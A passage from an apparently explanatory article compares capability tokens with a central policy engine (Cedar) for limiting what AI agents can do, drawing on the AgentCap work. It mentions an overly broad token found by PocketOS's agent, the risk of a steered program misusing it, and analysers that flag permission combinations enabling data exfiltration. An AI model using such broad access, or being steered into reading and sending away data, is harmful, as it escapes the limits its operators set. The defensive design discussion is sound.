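For a company with one database and its own agents, a central engine is probably simpler, since every request has to reach the database anyway. Tokens are more useful when agents pass work between organisations that don't share a server. AgentCap doesn't support that case, which Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao list as future work.

A token as broad as the one PocketOS's agent found recreates the ambient authority that tokens were meant to remove, because anyone who can steer the program holding it can use everything it covers. A capability protects against this only if it names one object and the program uses it for one purpose. A central policy can be just as broad, for example if it lets a clean-up agent delete every table.

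Neither design corrects a wrong grant. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao acknowledge that AgentCap can't compensate for a policy that permits too much or trusts the wrong source, and according to Cedar's documentation, developers are responsible for writing correct policies. Analysis can catch some policy mistakes. AgentCap's analyser found that nobody could ever use a tool for deleting customers, because one rule required a permission that another ruled out. It also checks for combinations of permissions that would let an agent read sensitive data and send it away.

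But these tools can only compare a policy with other written rules. If the owner of the orders table labels it "test" by mistake, Cedar correctly permits the deletion, all 32 variants produce the same decision, and replaying the log reproduces it. Only someone who knows what is in the table can notice the mistake.
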